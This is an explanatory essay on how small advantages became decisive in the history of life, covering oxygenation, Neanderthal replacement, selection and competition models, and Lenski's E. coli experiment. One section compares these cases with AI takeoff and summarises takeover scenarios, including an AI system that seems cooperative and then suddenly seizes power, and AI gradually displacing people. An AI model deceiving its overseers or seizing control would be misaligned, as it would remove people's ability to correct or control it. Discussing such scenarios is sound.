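# When small advantages became decisive in the history of life, and what this says about AI takeoff

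## What counts as a takeover, and why people compare it with AI

A few organisms with a new ability have come to dominate whole ecosystems. Many more had a real advantage over their neighbours but stayed rare, coexisted with them or died out. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often cite the dominant ones when predicting what more capable machines will do. These look like cases in which a small difference grew into control of nearly everything, although two of the best-known ones are more complicated.

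About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up permanently in the atmosphere, a change called the Great Oxidation Event. The oxygen came from cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste. Ozaki, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Anoxygenic photosynthesis and the delayed oxygenation of Earth’s atmosphere*, cite evidence of oxygen-producing photosynthesis as much as a billion years before the atmosphere changed. The delay seems surprising because water is far more abundant than the dissolved iron, hydrogen or sulphide that older photosynthetic bacteria needed, which should have helped cyanobacteria take over the oceans as soon as they evolved. Olejarz, Iwasa and colleagues (2021), in *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics*, think it natural to suppose that cyanobacteria existed in the meantime but were scarce.

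In the other case, modern humans replaced the Neanderthals, who had lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. The Neanderthals disappeared around 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of meeting modern humans from Africa, according to *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (2024). Modern humans had left Africa before, but those earlier migrations left no detectable ancestry in people alive today (Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues, *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, 2025).

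In both cases, the obvious explanation for the takeover was already true long before it happened. Cyanobacteria could already split water, and the humans were already *Homo sapiens*. Either something else must have changed, or the obvious explanation was wrong.

### Takeovers, niches and edges

A takeover happens when a newcomer gains control of most of an ecosystem's resources or space from the residents, the organisms already living there. The newcomer can arrive from elsewhere, as modern humans did in Neanderthal Europe, or evolve there, as cyanobacteria did on a planet that other photosynthetic bacteria already occupied.

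A takeover is defined by control, and a group can be old and varied without controlling much. Grasses are the standard example. *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution* (Erwin, 2017) reports that they had split into their major branches at least 25 million years before grasslands became widespread. Poor fossils don't explain the gap, because sediments from the interval contain grass phytoliths, tiny silica bodies that form in the plants, which shows that grasses were present but had little ecological effect. Erwin therefore separates novelty, a new feature of an organism, from innovation, a novelty with so much ecological or evolutionary impact that removing the organisms that have it would noticeably change how the ecological network works. A takeover requires more than innovation, since a pollinating insect may be vital to a meadow without controlling most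 of it.

A species' niche is the set of conditions and resources that allow it to survive and reproduce, including food, light, nutrients and enemies. Hallett and colleagues, who work from reconstructed climates, use a narrower definition that covers climate and vegetation. Niches matter here because two species compete only over what both need. Cyanobacteria and the earlier iron-using bacteria both needed light and phosphorus, but only the iron-users depended on dissolved iron, so a change in the iron supply could hurt them without hurting cyanobacteria.

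Biologists measure the advantage of one variant over another in the same population with the selection coefficient, s, which is the proportional advantage in reproduction per generation. If s = 0.01, the better type leaves 1% more surviving offspring. Averages can mislead, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fitness* uses the philosopher Robert Brandon's example of one organism that has two offspring every year and another that alternates between one and three. Both average two, but after ten generations the steady type has 1,024 descendants and the erratic type has 243. (The entry gives 512 for the steady type, which is the figure after nine generations.) Because growth compounds, a bad year reduces the number of descendants by a larger factor than a good year increases it, so an intermittent advantage helps less than its average suggests.

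Nobody can count the offspring of Archean bacteria or Ice Age hunters, so for most historical cases "edge" has to mean, more roughly, a difference in ability that should, other things being equal, let those who have it leave more descendants than their rivals.

### How an advantage comes to nothing

An absorbed advantage is a real edge that produces no takeover. This can happen in four ways, and the simplest is bad luck. Every new type starts rare, and its few members can drown, starve or fail to find a mate by chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of biology treat an organism's fitness as a disposition. An organism with a strong disposition to leave many offspring may still leave none, just as a fragile glass may never break.

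A newcomer may also survive but stay confined to the few places where its ability is useful. Olejarz and colleagues assume in their mathematical model that early cyanobacteria thrived in "privileged sites", such as lakes and rivers with little dissolved iron, and that cells kept drifting from there into waters where the older bacteria had the advantage.

In other habitats, the newcomer and the resident each keep part of the space. In some lakes and coastal waters today, sunlight reaches down into water without oxygen. Cyanobacteria and algae live near the top, and the older kinds of photosynthetic bacteria live underneath, where they survive on very dim light and get first use of the nutrients rising from below, as Ozaki and colleagues describe.

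Finally, the two may merge by interbreeding or, in microbes, by swapping genes. A useful trait then passes into the resident population without its first carriers replacing anyone. A single event can be partly a takeover and partly a merger. Modern humans took over from the Neanderthals but also interbred with them, and 2–3% of the ancestry of present-day people outside Africa comes from Neanderthals. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) proposes that the merger itself caused the disappearance, as small groups of modern humans kept arriving and the Neanderthals were absorbed into them.

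An advantage that is absorbed at first can become decisive later. Anyone surveying the world's vegetation during those 25 million years would have been right to call grasses a minor success.

### Edge, dominance and time

Discussions of takeovers often conflate the size of the initial advantage, the completeness of the final dominance, and the time between them. Suppose a type starts as one in a million of a population, has a constant advantage s, and isn't lost to chance while it is rare. Each generation, the ratio of its numbers to everyone else's grows by a factor of 1 + s. It reaches half the population after about 1,390 generations if s = 0.01, and after about 145 if s = 0.1. In both cases the type eventually replaces every other, an outcome called fixation, so complete dominance is poor evidence that the winner started with a large advantage.

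How long a takeover takes also depends on the length of a generation. A microbe that divides once an hour goes through 1,390 generations in about two months, while people, at 25 years a generation, would take nearly 35,000 years.

A long delay before a group expands does not show that its advantage was small. Palaeontologists call the gap between a group's origin and its later expansion a macroevolutionary lag, and Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, divides the causes into internal and external ones. The internal cause is that the famous trait may be only one of several that the group needs, so it expands little until it has evolved the rest. External causes include a mass extinction that removes competitors, a change of climate that enlarges the suitable habitat, and the group's arrival in a region that is empty or has only weak competitors. He suspects that big expansions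 often, and perhaps almost always, need both an internal and an external change, which can happen far apart in time.

How fast a takeover was therefore depends on when you start measuring. The same takeover will usually look slow if you measure from when the ability first appeared, but may look very quick if you measure from when the balance began to shift.

### The trouble with "it won, so it was better"

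If the only evidence that a newcomer was superior is that it won, then its superiority cannot explain why it won. Pence and Ramsey, two philosophers of biology, make the general point that if fitness is defined by actual evolutionary outcomes, it cannot cause those outcomes, and "survival of the fittest" means only the survival of those that survive. The usual solution is to treat fitness as a disposition that an organism has before the outcome and whatever the outcome turns out to be, though philosophers still disagree about how to write that disposition as a formula. So in historical cases, evidence of an advantage has to come from something other than the victory.

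Whether a trait is an advantage depends on the environment, which is easy to overlook when explaining the rise of oxygen. Some models treat the event as a direct response to the evolution of water-splitting photosynthesis. Olejarz and colleagues object that these models rest on an unstated assumption that cyanobacteria had an inherent advantage. The older kinds of bacteria dominate in places that have light but no oxygen today, which are the closest modern match to the early ocean. A cell needs more energy to get electrons from water than from iron or sulphide, both of which may also interfere directly with the oxygen-making machinery. Water-splitting photosynthesis may therefore have been a handicap when it first appeared, even though it now looks like a decisive advantage.

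Modern humans may not even have needed an advantage to replace the Neanderthals. The genetic-dilution paper groups the explanations under demography, environment, competition and interbreeding, which can all be true at once. Only competition plainly requires modern humans to have been better at something.

Hallett and colleagues make a sounder kind of argument. They gathered 479 dated records of human occupation in Africa, matched each to the climate of its time and place, and found that people began to use a wider range of habitats, from dense forest to desert, about 70,000 years ago. The successful migration out of Africa came some 20,000 years later. This order of events does not prove that the wider niche caused the migration's success. But the evidence comes from Africa, mostly from before the migration, and it could have shown no such widening.

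### What AI writers take from these cases

AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and people describe it by its speed and by who leads. There is no agreed threshold for "human-level". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of fields. The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided takeoffs by speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As the researcher Katja Grace summarises it in her reading guide *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Geologists could not tell these three apart in rocks 2.4 billion years old, so a change they call "sudden" may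 have taken far longer than one an AI forecaster would call sudden.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. It is the closest concept in the AI debate to a takeover, though a holder could have the advantage without taking over. A commenter on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) suggested that the United States may have had such an advantage just after the Second World War, when it alone had atomic bombs, and chose not to use it. Another commenter doubted that the United States ever had one, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry.

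Three arguments about AI draw on cases from the history of life. One concerns sudden progress. A human brain has roughly three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, yet humans have spread over the whole planet and chimpanzees have not. Proponents argue that if a moderate change in the brain once made such a large difference in ability, AI could make a similar jump with little warning.

Another comparison concerns one developer's lead over the rest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as part of the "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, the quality of a developer's systems determines how fast those systems improve. Whoever is slightly ahead at that moment pulls further ahead, until nobody can catch up. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of "mere months"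 could be decisive. This resembles the way a small selective advantage, s, compounds over many generations.

In the last argument, AI is the newcomer and humanity is the resident. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, compares humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Amadori and colleagues find that those who expect people to lose control describe a wide range of scenarios. At one end, a single system that has seemed cooperative suddenly seizes power. At the other, AI systems replace people in one economic, political and social role after another until little is left for people to decide. The slow version is closer to most ecological replacements, in which the newcomer seldom attacks the resident.

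A case may be relevant to one of these arguments but not another. For instance, the long delay before grasses became widespread is somewhat relevant to timing, but not to whether a leader can stay ahead of nearly equal rivals.

### Questions for every case

Five questions make it possible to compare bacteria, beetles and people on the same terms.

1. How large was the edge, judged by something other than the outcome? A measured growth rate is best. Where there is none, the physiology of living relatives or evidence from before the takeover has to serve.
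2. How far did the niches overlap? A newcomer that needs what the resident needs must displace it or fail, whereas one that lives on something else can become abundant and leave the resident where it was.
3. Did success feed further success? In the model of Ozaki and colleagues, rising oxygen strips the deep ocean of the dissolved iron that the rival bacteria live on, which lets the oxygen-producers expand and release still more.
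4. What held the newcomer back? It may have been a missing nutrient, a barrier such as a desert, small numbers, or simply residents who were there first.
5. Could the residents adapt, or acquire the same ability? They might evolve a defence, pick up the useful genes by interbreeding or, if they are people, copy the tool.

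## What mathematical models say about small advantages

Mathematical biologists define exactly the size of an advantage and the overlap between two niches, so they can calculate how large an advantage a newcomer needs to displace a resident. The answer depends at least as much on the situation as on the newcomer. In some situations any advantage is enough, given time. In others, a newcomer that is 50% better than the resident gets only a share of the habitat, or a clearly better newcomer cannot establish itself at all.

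### Most advantages die out while they are rare

In the 1920s, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how often a better type that starts with a single individual survives early bad luck, in a paper reprinted in his *Selected genetic papers* (1990). He built on a method of Ronald Fisher's. Charlesworth (2022) explains in *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* that Fisher saw that while a type is very rare, you can follow its carriers as a randomly branching family and ignore everyone else.

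Suppose that each carrier leaves 1 + s surviving offspring on average, while everyone else leaves one. The actual number varies from carrier to carrier according to the Poisson distribution, which applies when many potential offspring each have a small chance of surviving. Let x be the probability that the line descending from one carrier eventually dies out. That happens only if the lines of all its offspring die out too, which for Poisson numbers means that

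x = exp[−(1 + s)(1 − x)].

When s is small, the solution is close to x = 1 − 2s, so the new type has a chance of about 2s to survive and spread to fixation. At s = 0.01, it dies out about 98 times in 100.

Types with larger advantages also often die out. A type with a 10% advantage dies out about 80% of the time, which Charlesworth notes often surprises students. (The 2s rule gives exactly 80% and the full equation gives 82%, so the rule slightly overstates the chance of survival here.) Haldane calculated that even a type with twice as many offspring as its rivals dies out about one time in five.

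A new type is most likely to die out at the very beginning. With s = 0.01, 36% of new types leave no offspring. Bürger (2026), in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes*, derives a limit on how long the high risk lasts. By his formula, a line with s = 0.01 that still exists after about 240 generations has at least a 90% chance of lasting for good.

Having more copies protects a type, as time does. A common rule of thumb, which *Investigating the Consequences of Interference between Multiple CD8+ T Cell Escape Mutations* applies to HIV, treats a type as safe once it has 1/s copies, or 100 copies at s = 0.01. This is a little optimistic, because if each of the 100 lines has a 98% chance of dying out, the chance that they all do is 0.98^100, or about 13%.

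A shortage of useful mutations can also delay a takeover. A mutation with a 1% advantage has to arise independently about 34 times for an even chance that at least one of them spreads. If it arises once every 1,000 generations, that takes about 34,000 generations. Luck can also determine which adaptation a population ends up with. Human populations exposed to malaria have evolved resistance through several different genetic changes, and Charlesworth attributes this kind of variety to chance in which useful mutations survive.

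The 2s rule holds for a large population of constant size in which reproductive success is not too uneven. If a few individuals produce most of the next generation, an advantageous type is more likely to die out by chance. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* generalizes the rule to 2s divided by the variance in offspring number. That variance is about 1 in the Poisson case, but if it were 10, a 1% advantage would succeed only once in 500 attempts.

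Growth has the opposite effect. In a population growing at rate r, each carrier of the new type leaves (1 + s)(1 + r) offspring on average, and the extra offspring help protect the type from early loss, as UBC's *Rates of Evolution* points out. If the population grows by 5% per generation for long enough, a type with a 1% advantage survives about 11% of the time, compared with 2% in a population of constant size.

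Sometimes the new type causes the growth. A microbe might release an enzyme that frees food for all its neighbours. Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, find that the chance of fixation can then rise well above 2s, especially if the population begins to grow while the type is still rare. The effect disappears in very large populations, where a single mutant increases the population too slowly to benefit from the growth.

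In very small populations, chance can outweigh the advantage. Joshi and colleagues start from a standard formula by Gustave Malécot and Motoo Kimura, which covers populations of any size. In an idealised population of 50, it gives a type with a 1% advantage a 3.1% chance of fixation and a type with a 1% *disadvantage* a 1.2% chance, so fixation in a group that small is weak evidence that the winning type was better.

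### How fast a better type spreads

Once a type with advantage s is common enough that chance is unlikely to eliminate it, its spread is predictable. Its ratio to the other type grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation, a rule that goes back to Haldane's *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection* (1924). The logarithm of this ratio, called the log odds, therefore grows by about s per generation.

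When a type grows from 1% of a population to 99%, its ratio to the rest rises from 1:99 to 99:1, a 9,801-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so with an advantage of s per generation, the change takes about 9.2/s generations. That is 920 generations at s = 0.01 and 92 at s = 0.1 (96 without the approximation). In Haldane's example, an advantage of one in a thousand, it takes 9,184 generations. He pointed out that the same equations cover two species that do not interbreed but live on the same resources, so they can also describe one species replacing another.

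The spread looks uneven even though the log odds rise steadily. With s = 0.01, the better type takes about 920 generations to go from one in a million to 1% of the population, 240 more to reach 10%, another 440 to reach 90%, and another 240 to reach 99%. An observer who first notices the type at 1% has therefore missed half the time it takes to rise from one in a million to 99%.

Complete fixation takes longer. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022), a textbook chapter, gives the time from a single mutant to fixation as roughly (2/s) × ln N generations, where N is the population size. For s = 0.01, that is about 2,800 generations in a population of a million and about 4,100 in a population of a billion. Fixation takes only about 50% longer in a population a thousand times larger because the mutant type multiplies exponentially for most of the way to fixation.

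These are averages, and they are least reliable when a type is very rare or has almost replaced the others. *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation* (2019) shows that the time to fixation can vary substantially even in very large populations, because chance still matters at both of these stages.

Inheritance can also slow the spread of an advantage. A recessive gene has an effect only in individuals that inherit two copies, and while the gene is rare, almost none do. Haldane calculated that, at an advantage of one in a thousand, a recessive trait needs 309,780 generations to rise from 0.001% of the population to 1%, while a dominant trait, which needs only one copy, takes 6,920. He concluded that useful recessive traits could hardly spread in randomly mating populations unless they were extraordinarily valuable. But *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation* finds that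 the total time to fixation depends surprisingly little on dominance. The two results are compatible if the few recessive genes that succeed are mostly those that got through the slow early stage quickly by chance.

Biologists can also run the formula backwards to estimate an advantage from how quickly one form replaced another. A dark form of the peppered moth appeared in Manchester in 1848 and had completely replaced the pale form there by about 1900. Haldane assumed that the dark form made up at most 1% of the moths in 1848 and at least 99% fifty generations later. He calculated that dark moths must have left at least 50% more surviving offspring than pale ones, and that they would have been in the majority after only 13 generations. This is a good estimate of how strong selection must have been if selection caused the change, but it is not independent evidence that dark moths had an advantage.

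A type can also take over without benefiting its species. Haldane noted that if a type's only advantage is being better armed in fights with other members of its species over food or mates, the population will tend to shrink as the trait spreads, and may even disappear.

### Excluding the resident or sharing with it

In the models so far, the better type always wins if it survives its early days, because both types compete for exactly the same things. Two species usually differ in what they eat, where they live or what eats them, so the better one may not drive the other out.

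The standard equations for this case are those of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, also from the 1920s. Let N₁ be the number of residents and N₂ the number of newcomers. The growth rates per individual are

resident: r₁(1 − a₁₁N₁ − a₁₂N₂)

newcomer: r₂(1 − a₂₁N₁ − a₂₂N₂).

Each r is the rate at which a species would grow in an empty habitat. The a's measure crowding. For example, a₁₂ is how much each newcomer slows the growth of the residents, and a₁₁ is how much each resident slows the growth of its own kind.

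When residents fill a habitat, their numbers stop growing, so a₁₁N₁ = 1 and N₁ = 1/a₁₁. If a few newcomers then arrive, they are too few to crowd anyone, so their growth rate is r₂(1 − a₂₁/a₁₁). They can increase only if a₂₁ is smaller than a₁₁, which means that residents hold back newcomers less than they hold back each other. By the same reasoning, a few residents can recover in a habitat full of newcomers only if a₁₂ is smaller than a₂₂. If both conditions hold, neither species can eliminate the other, so they coexist.

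Ecologists usually rewrite these conditions with two quantities that have a clearer meaning. Niche overlap, ρ, compares crowding between the species with crowding within them:

ρ = √(a₁₂a₂₁ / a₁₁a₂₂).

The fitness ratio, κ, compares how much the resident suffers from crowding of both kinds with how much the newcomer does:

κ = √(a₁₁a₁₂ / a₂₂a₂₁).

A κ of 1.5 means that the newcomer is 50% better. Dividing ρ by κ gives a₂₁/a₁₁, so the newcomer can get in if κ is greater than ρ. Multiplying them gives a₁₂/a₂₂, so the resident can recover if κ is less than 1/ρ. The two species therefore coexist when

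ρ < κ < 1/ρ,

a condition that biologists have since tested with bacteria. If ρ = 0.5, a newcomer must be more than twice as good as the resident to drive it out. If ρ = 0.99, an edge of just over 1% is enough. The condition is symmetrical, so at ρ = 0.5 even a newcomer that is only 60% as good as the resident can get in and stay.

A newcomer can also take over without excluding any other species. The following figures come from solving the equations at ρ = 0.5 for two species that would be equally numerous on their own.

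| Fitness ratio (κ) | Residents left, compared with before | Newcomers' share of all individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 93% | 19% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 53% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 73% |
| 1.9 | 7% | 94% |
| 2 or more | 0% | 100% |

At κ = 1.5 the species coexist permanently, but the newcomer makes up nearly three-quarters of the individuals and the resident's population has fallen by two-thirds. With more overlap, a much smaller advantage has the same effect. At ρ = 0.9, a newcomer that is 5% better ends up with 72% of the individuals.

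The growth rates r₁ and r₂ do not appear in the condition. In these equations they affect only how quickly the populations change, so a species that multiplies very fast in an empty habitat can still lose once the habitat is full. However, versions of the theory for annual plants include growth in the fitness ratio.

Chance still matters when species differ in their niches. *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion in a population* (Badali and Zilman, 2020) adds random births and deaths to the Lotka–Volterra equations for two equally good species. In this model, an invader's probability of success falls in a straight line as niche overlap, ρ, rises. A lone invader's death rate is about ρ times its birth rate, so its chance of success is about 1 − ρ. At an overlap of 0.5 it succeeds half the time, and at 0.99 about once in 100 attempts. For an invader that is no better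 than the resident, a different niche raises the chance of success far more than a 1% advantage in reproduction would.

Badali and Zilman also calculated how long two species coexist before one dies out by chance. If their niches differ at all, that time grows exponentially with population size, so large populations can coexist practically forever. If their niches overlap completely, the time grows much more slowly, and one species eventually dies out even though neither has an advantage.

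Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can competitive effects and responses of alien and native species predict invasion*, grew five alien and five native plant species from southern China in pots, alone and in pairs, and weighed them after five months. They could calculate ρ and κ for 24 pairs. The theory predicted that the alien would drive out the native in six pairs, the native would keep out the alien in nine, and the two would coexist in four. In the other five, whichever species was there first would win. These predictions are based on the growth of individual plants, and the researchers did not observe populations replacing each other. The aliens were not generally superior, and coexistence was the least common predicted outcome.

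Competition over a single resource is the extreme case. Every species has a break-even level of the resource, below which its population shrinks. A resident species alone in a habitat grows until it has used the resource down to this level. Suppose the level is 10 units, and a newcomer arrives that needs only 9.9. The newcomer can grow at 10 units, and its growth pushes the resource down towards 9.9, so the resident's population slowly shrinks. The ecologist David Tilman generalized this into the rule that the species able to survive on the least of a single limiting resource wins, however small the difference. In the coexistence condition, ρ is then 1, so no value lies between ρ and 1/ρ.

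The species with the lower requirement eventually wins however small the difference, but a smaller difference makes this take longer. If the species are otherwise alike, a 1% lower requirement gives roughly a 1% advantage per generation, so growing from 1% to 99% of the total again takes about 900 generations. A change of climate or a new disease could easily interrupt the process.

Real habitats usually have more than one limiting resource. Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024), in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, show that the number of species that can stably coexist is generally no greater than the number of resources. Whether two species coexist on two resources depends on how much of each resource the environment supplies, so a change in supply can turn coexistence into exclusion, or the reverse, without any change in the organisms.

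### When being first matters more than being better

Niche overlap can be greater than 1, which means that each species harms the other more than it harms itself, for example by releasing a poison that its own kind tolerates. A small population of either species then cannot grow among a large population of the other, so whichever is established first keeps the habitat. This priority effect occurs when κ lies between 1/ρ and ρ, which is the coexistence condition with its bounds swapped. At ρ = 1.25, a newcomer must be more than 25% better than the resident to get in, so one that is 20% better fails. The five first-come pairs in the experiment by Wu and colleagues were of this kind.

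A system is bistable if it has two stable states and its history determines which one it reaches. A very small difference at the start can then determine the outcome. For example, two equally good species with ρ = 1.25 might arrive in an empty habitat together, with 51 of one for every 49 of the other. The more numerous species does slightly more harm than it suffers, so its lead grows, which increases the harm it does. If both could multiply 2.7-fold per generation in an empty habitat, the equations show the ratio going from 51:49 to 99:1 in about 50 generations. A constant 10% advantage would produce the same change in about 48 generations, even though the winner here has no advantage except its numbers.

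With a constant advantage, the log odds rise by the same amount each generation, whereas with this kind of feedback they rise faster as the lead grows, at least until the loser becomes scarce. In the example, the early lead doubles about every six generations, so two species can look evenly matched for a while before one quickly pulls ahead.

But this kind of feedback initially protects the resident, because a newcomer is rare when it arrives and is therefore at a disadvantage. The feedback begins to favour the newcomer only if something, such as a large immigration or a disaster among the residents, makes it common enough.

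Newcomers can have trouble with small numbers even when there is no resident. In many species individuals do better in company, because they need to find mates, defend each other or attract pollinators. Their growth rate therefore falls when the population is small, which ecologists call an Allee effect, after the American zoologist Warder Allee. In severe cases the growth rate becomes negative below a threshold. A simple equation for the growth rate per individual is

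r(1 − N/K)(N/A − 1),

where K is the number the habitat can support and A is the threshold. With K = 1,000 and A = 50, a group of 40 dies out and a group of 60 grows towards 1,000. The species, its abilities and the habitat are the same in both cases.

With an Allee effect, it matters whether newcomers arrive together. Under the 2s rule, each arrival has its own small chance of success, so 34 arrivals spread over a century are as likely to produce at least one success as 34 at once. With an Allee threshold of 50, a hundred individuals released together will probably succeed, but ten groups of ten will all fail if each dies out before the next arrives.

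Bistability can also occur inside one population. In a 1931 paper, Haldane cited a result in purple-eyed fruit flies, where either of two recessive genes shortened life on its own but the two together lengthened it. He then modeled a similar case, with two genes that are slightly harmful apart but can be useful together. He found two stable states, one in which neither gene is common and one in which both are. A population can stay in the inferior state indefinitely, because the first carriers of one gene seldom carry the other, so they suffer the harm without the benefit. This may be one reason some groups expand little until they have all the traits they need.

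Positive feedback between an organism and its surroundings can produce two stable states as well, as in some models of the rise of oxygen.

### What the models leave out

All of these formulas assume a constant advantage, but real environments change. Using the average advantage does not fully solve this problem, because timing matters when a type is rare. *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* compares specialist mutations, which help in one environment and hurt in another, with mutations that are equally good in both. Even when the two kinds have the same long-run growth, and so would be equal under a constant-advantage model, the specialists are more likely to reach fixation. A specialist mutation that arises just as its good period begins can become numerous before conditions become unfavorable.

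The residents also keep evolving. In the simplest models, one useful mutation spreads through the whole population before the next arises. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* estimates that this holds only if the population produces no more than about one useful mutation per 100 generations. Many populations produce more, so the mutations compete, and one that has nearly taken over can still lose to a better one that arises later in individuals without it. This has happened repeatedly in laboratory populations of bacteria. Because of this competition, a larger population may adapt hardly any faster when useful mutations are plentiful, whereas doubling the population doubles the speed of adaptation when they are scarce.

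The formula for a rise from 1% to 99% therefore works best when the rise is fast. The resident has 920 generations to evolve a response at s = 0.01 and 92 at s = 0.1, so a variant with a small advantage may lose because it spreads too slowly.

The basic models also leave out geography, so every organism competes with every other. Real organisms mostly compete with their neighbours, who are often relatives. Haldane gave an example with three litters, each with 20 embryos and room for only ten. One litter is all strong, one is all weak and one is half and half, and strong embryos are 50% more likely to survive when they compete with weak ones. If all 60 competed freely, 18 strong and 12 weak would survive. But the advantage makes a difference only in the mixed litter, so 16 strong and 14 weak survive. When the better type competes mainly with its own kind, much of its advantage has no effect.

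Distance adds delay. In the standard equation for spread across a landscape, a better type advances as a front at a speed of about √(2s) times the typical distance between parent and offspring. If that distance is one kilometre and s = 0.01, the front moves about 140 metres per generation. It needs roughly 7,000 generations to cross 1,000 kilometres, even though the change at any one place takes a small fraction of that time.

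Clustering can also help newcomers. An Allee effect usually depends on how many individuals live close enough to meet, so a group that would be too sparse to survive across a whole region may be large enough in a single valley. It can spread outwards from there, with individuals at the edge still close to others behind them.

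## What laboratory experiments found

For most historical takeovers, nobody can measure the winner's advantage separately from its victory. Microbes are easier to study, because many go through several generations a day and survive freezing. Biologists can thaw an ancestor, grow it in the same flask as its descendants and measure which multiplies faster.

### Twelve populations on one sugar

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Each day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply about a hundredfold, or about 6.6 generations, use up the glucose and starve until the next transfer. The populations have now passed 75,000 generations, and researchers freeze a sample of each population every 500 generations.

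Researchers measure relative fitness by growing two strains together for a day and dividing one strain's growth rate by the other's. Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* that a harmless genetic difference gives the two strains' colonies different colours. If one strain multiplies 100-fold and the other 105-fold, the second has a relative fitness of ln 105 / ln 100, or about 1.01. That means about 0.7% more cells per doubling, so it is not quite the same as an s of 0.01. A strain with this advantage would take about 1,300 generations, or 200 days, to grow from 1% of the population to 99%.

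*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports that all twelve populations became fitter, quickly at first and then more slowly. Many useful mutations lost to better ones, as the models predict for populations that produce several at once. These bacteria do not exchange genes, so useful mutations in different cells cannot combine in one descendant. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* (McDonald, 2019) calls the resulting slowdown clonal interference.

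Suppose one lineage has a 5% advantage over the original type and another has 3%. While both are rare, both grow at the original type's expense. As the 5% lineage becomes common, the population's average fitness rises above that of the 3% lineage, which starts to shrink even though its mutation is as useful as before. It can recover if one of its members acquires another useful mutation before the lineage dies out.

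In most of the flasks no lineage took over, although competition for a single sugar should eventually produce one winner. Benjamin Good and colleagues sequenced frozen samples covering 60,000 generations and found that at least nine of the twelve populations had split into coexisting lineages, as Markov (2017) reports in *Evolution in an unchanging environment*. In some populations the lineages coexisted for more than 10,000 generations, while new mutations kept spreading within each lineage without either displacing the other. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* argues that clonal interference, which only delays a winner, can hardly explain such long coexistence, and that the lineages probably had different ecological roles.

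Biologists understand one of these pairs fairly well. Its two types are called L and S, after their large and small colonies. L grows faster on glucose, but more of its cells die once the glucose runs out. S survives starvation better and, in Blount's account, feeds on what dead L cells release. Turner and colleagues emphasise another by-product, the acetate that the bacteria release as they grow on glucose. Each type does better when it is rare, so neither eliminates the other, even though L grows faster on the only sugar supplied. They coexisted for more than 14,000 generations, and no third strain arose that could replace them both, according to *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*. Lenski had kept the glucose low partly to prevent this kind of coexistence.

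A shorter experiment could easily have ended before a new coexisting lineage emerged. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* puts the average time for this to happen in Lenski's flasks at about 16,000 generations. That paper's own experiment ran for up to about 3,000 generations with several kinds of bacteria and produced no such lineages.

### The population that evolved to use citrate

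The liquid in the flasks also contains citrate, at twelve times the concentration of glucose. The citrate keeps iron dissolved, and Blount traces the large amount to a recipe another laboratory developed around 1950 for work with penicillin. *E. coli* can digest citrate but normally cannot bring it into the cell when oxygen is present, so for about 31,000 generations most of the potential food in every flask went unused.

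On 25 January 2003, one population looked unusually cloudy. The researchers suspected contamination, threw it out and restarted it in March from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Twenty days later it turned cloudy again. According to Blount, the researchers then tested bacteria from each day's culture. None of those from 8 April could grow on citrate, but 70% to 97% of those from 9 to 14 April could. By 14 April, the flask had become about ten times as cloudy as the others.

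The ability to use citrate was older than this sudden rise. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) reports a citrate user in the sample from generation 31,500. An accidental duplication of DNA had put a copy of an unused transporter gene next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present.

To measure the benefit of this first step, they built it into a cell from the same population that could not use citrate. The new strain took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start growing on citrate, and then it grew only erratically. In the main experiment, the next transfer always came within 24 hours. Even so, the strain had a 1.0% advantage over its otherwise identical parent. A constant advantage of that size would take about 200 days to raise a strain from 1% to 99% of the population, so it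 cannot explain a change that took only days.

Later citrate users carried more copies of the rearranged DNA, in one case nine in a row. When the researchers put many copies into the same kind of cell, it grew on citrate about as well as a citrate user from generation 33,000. The extra copies are therefore enough to explain the sudden rise, although other mutations may have contributed.

Earlier mutations mattered too. Blount restarted evolution from frozen cells to see whether the ability would evolve again. He found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion descended from cells of the first 15,000 generations. Across all the replays, which used 270 strains from different times, the ability evolved again 17 times, always from cells of generation 20,000 or later. When Blount and colleagues gave the original strain many copies of the new DNA, it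 still grew poorly on citrate, so something in the later cells' genomes made the transporter more useful.

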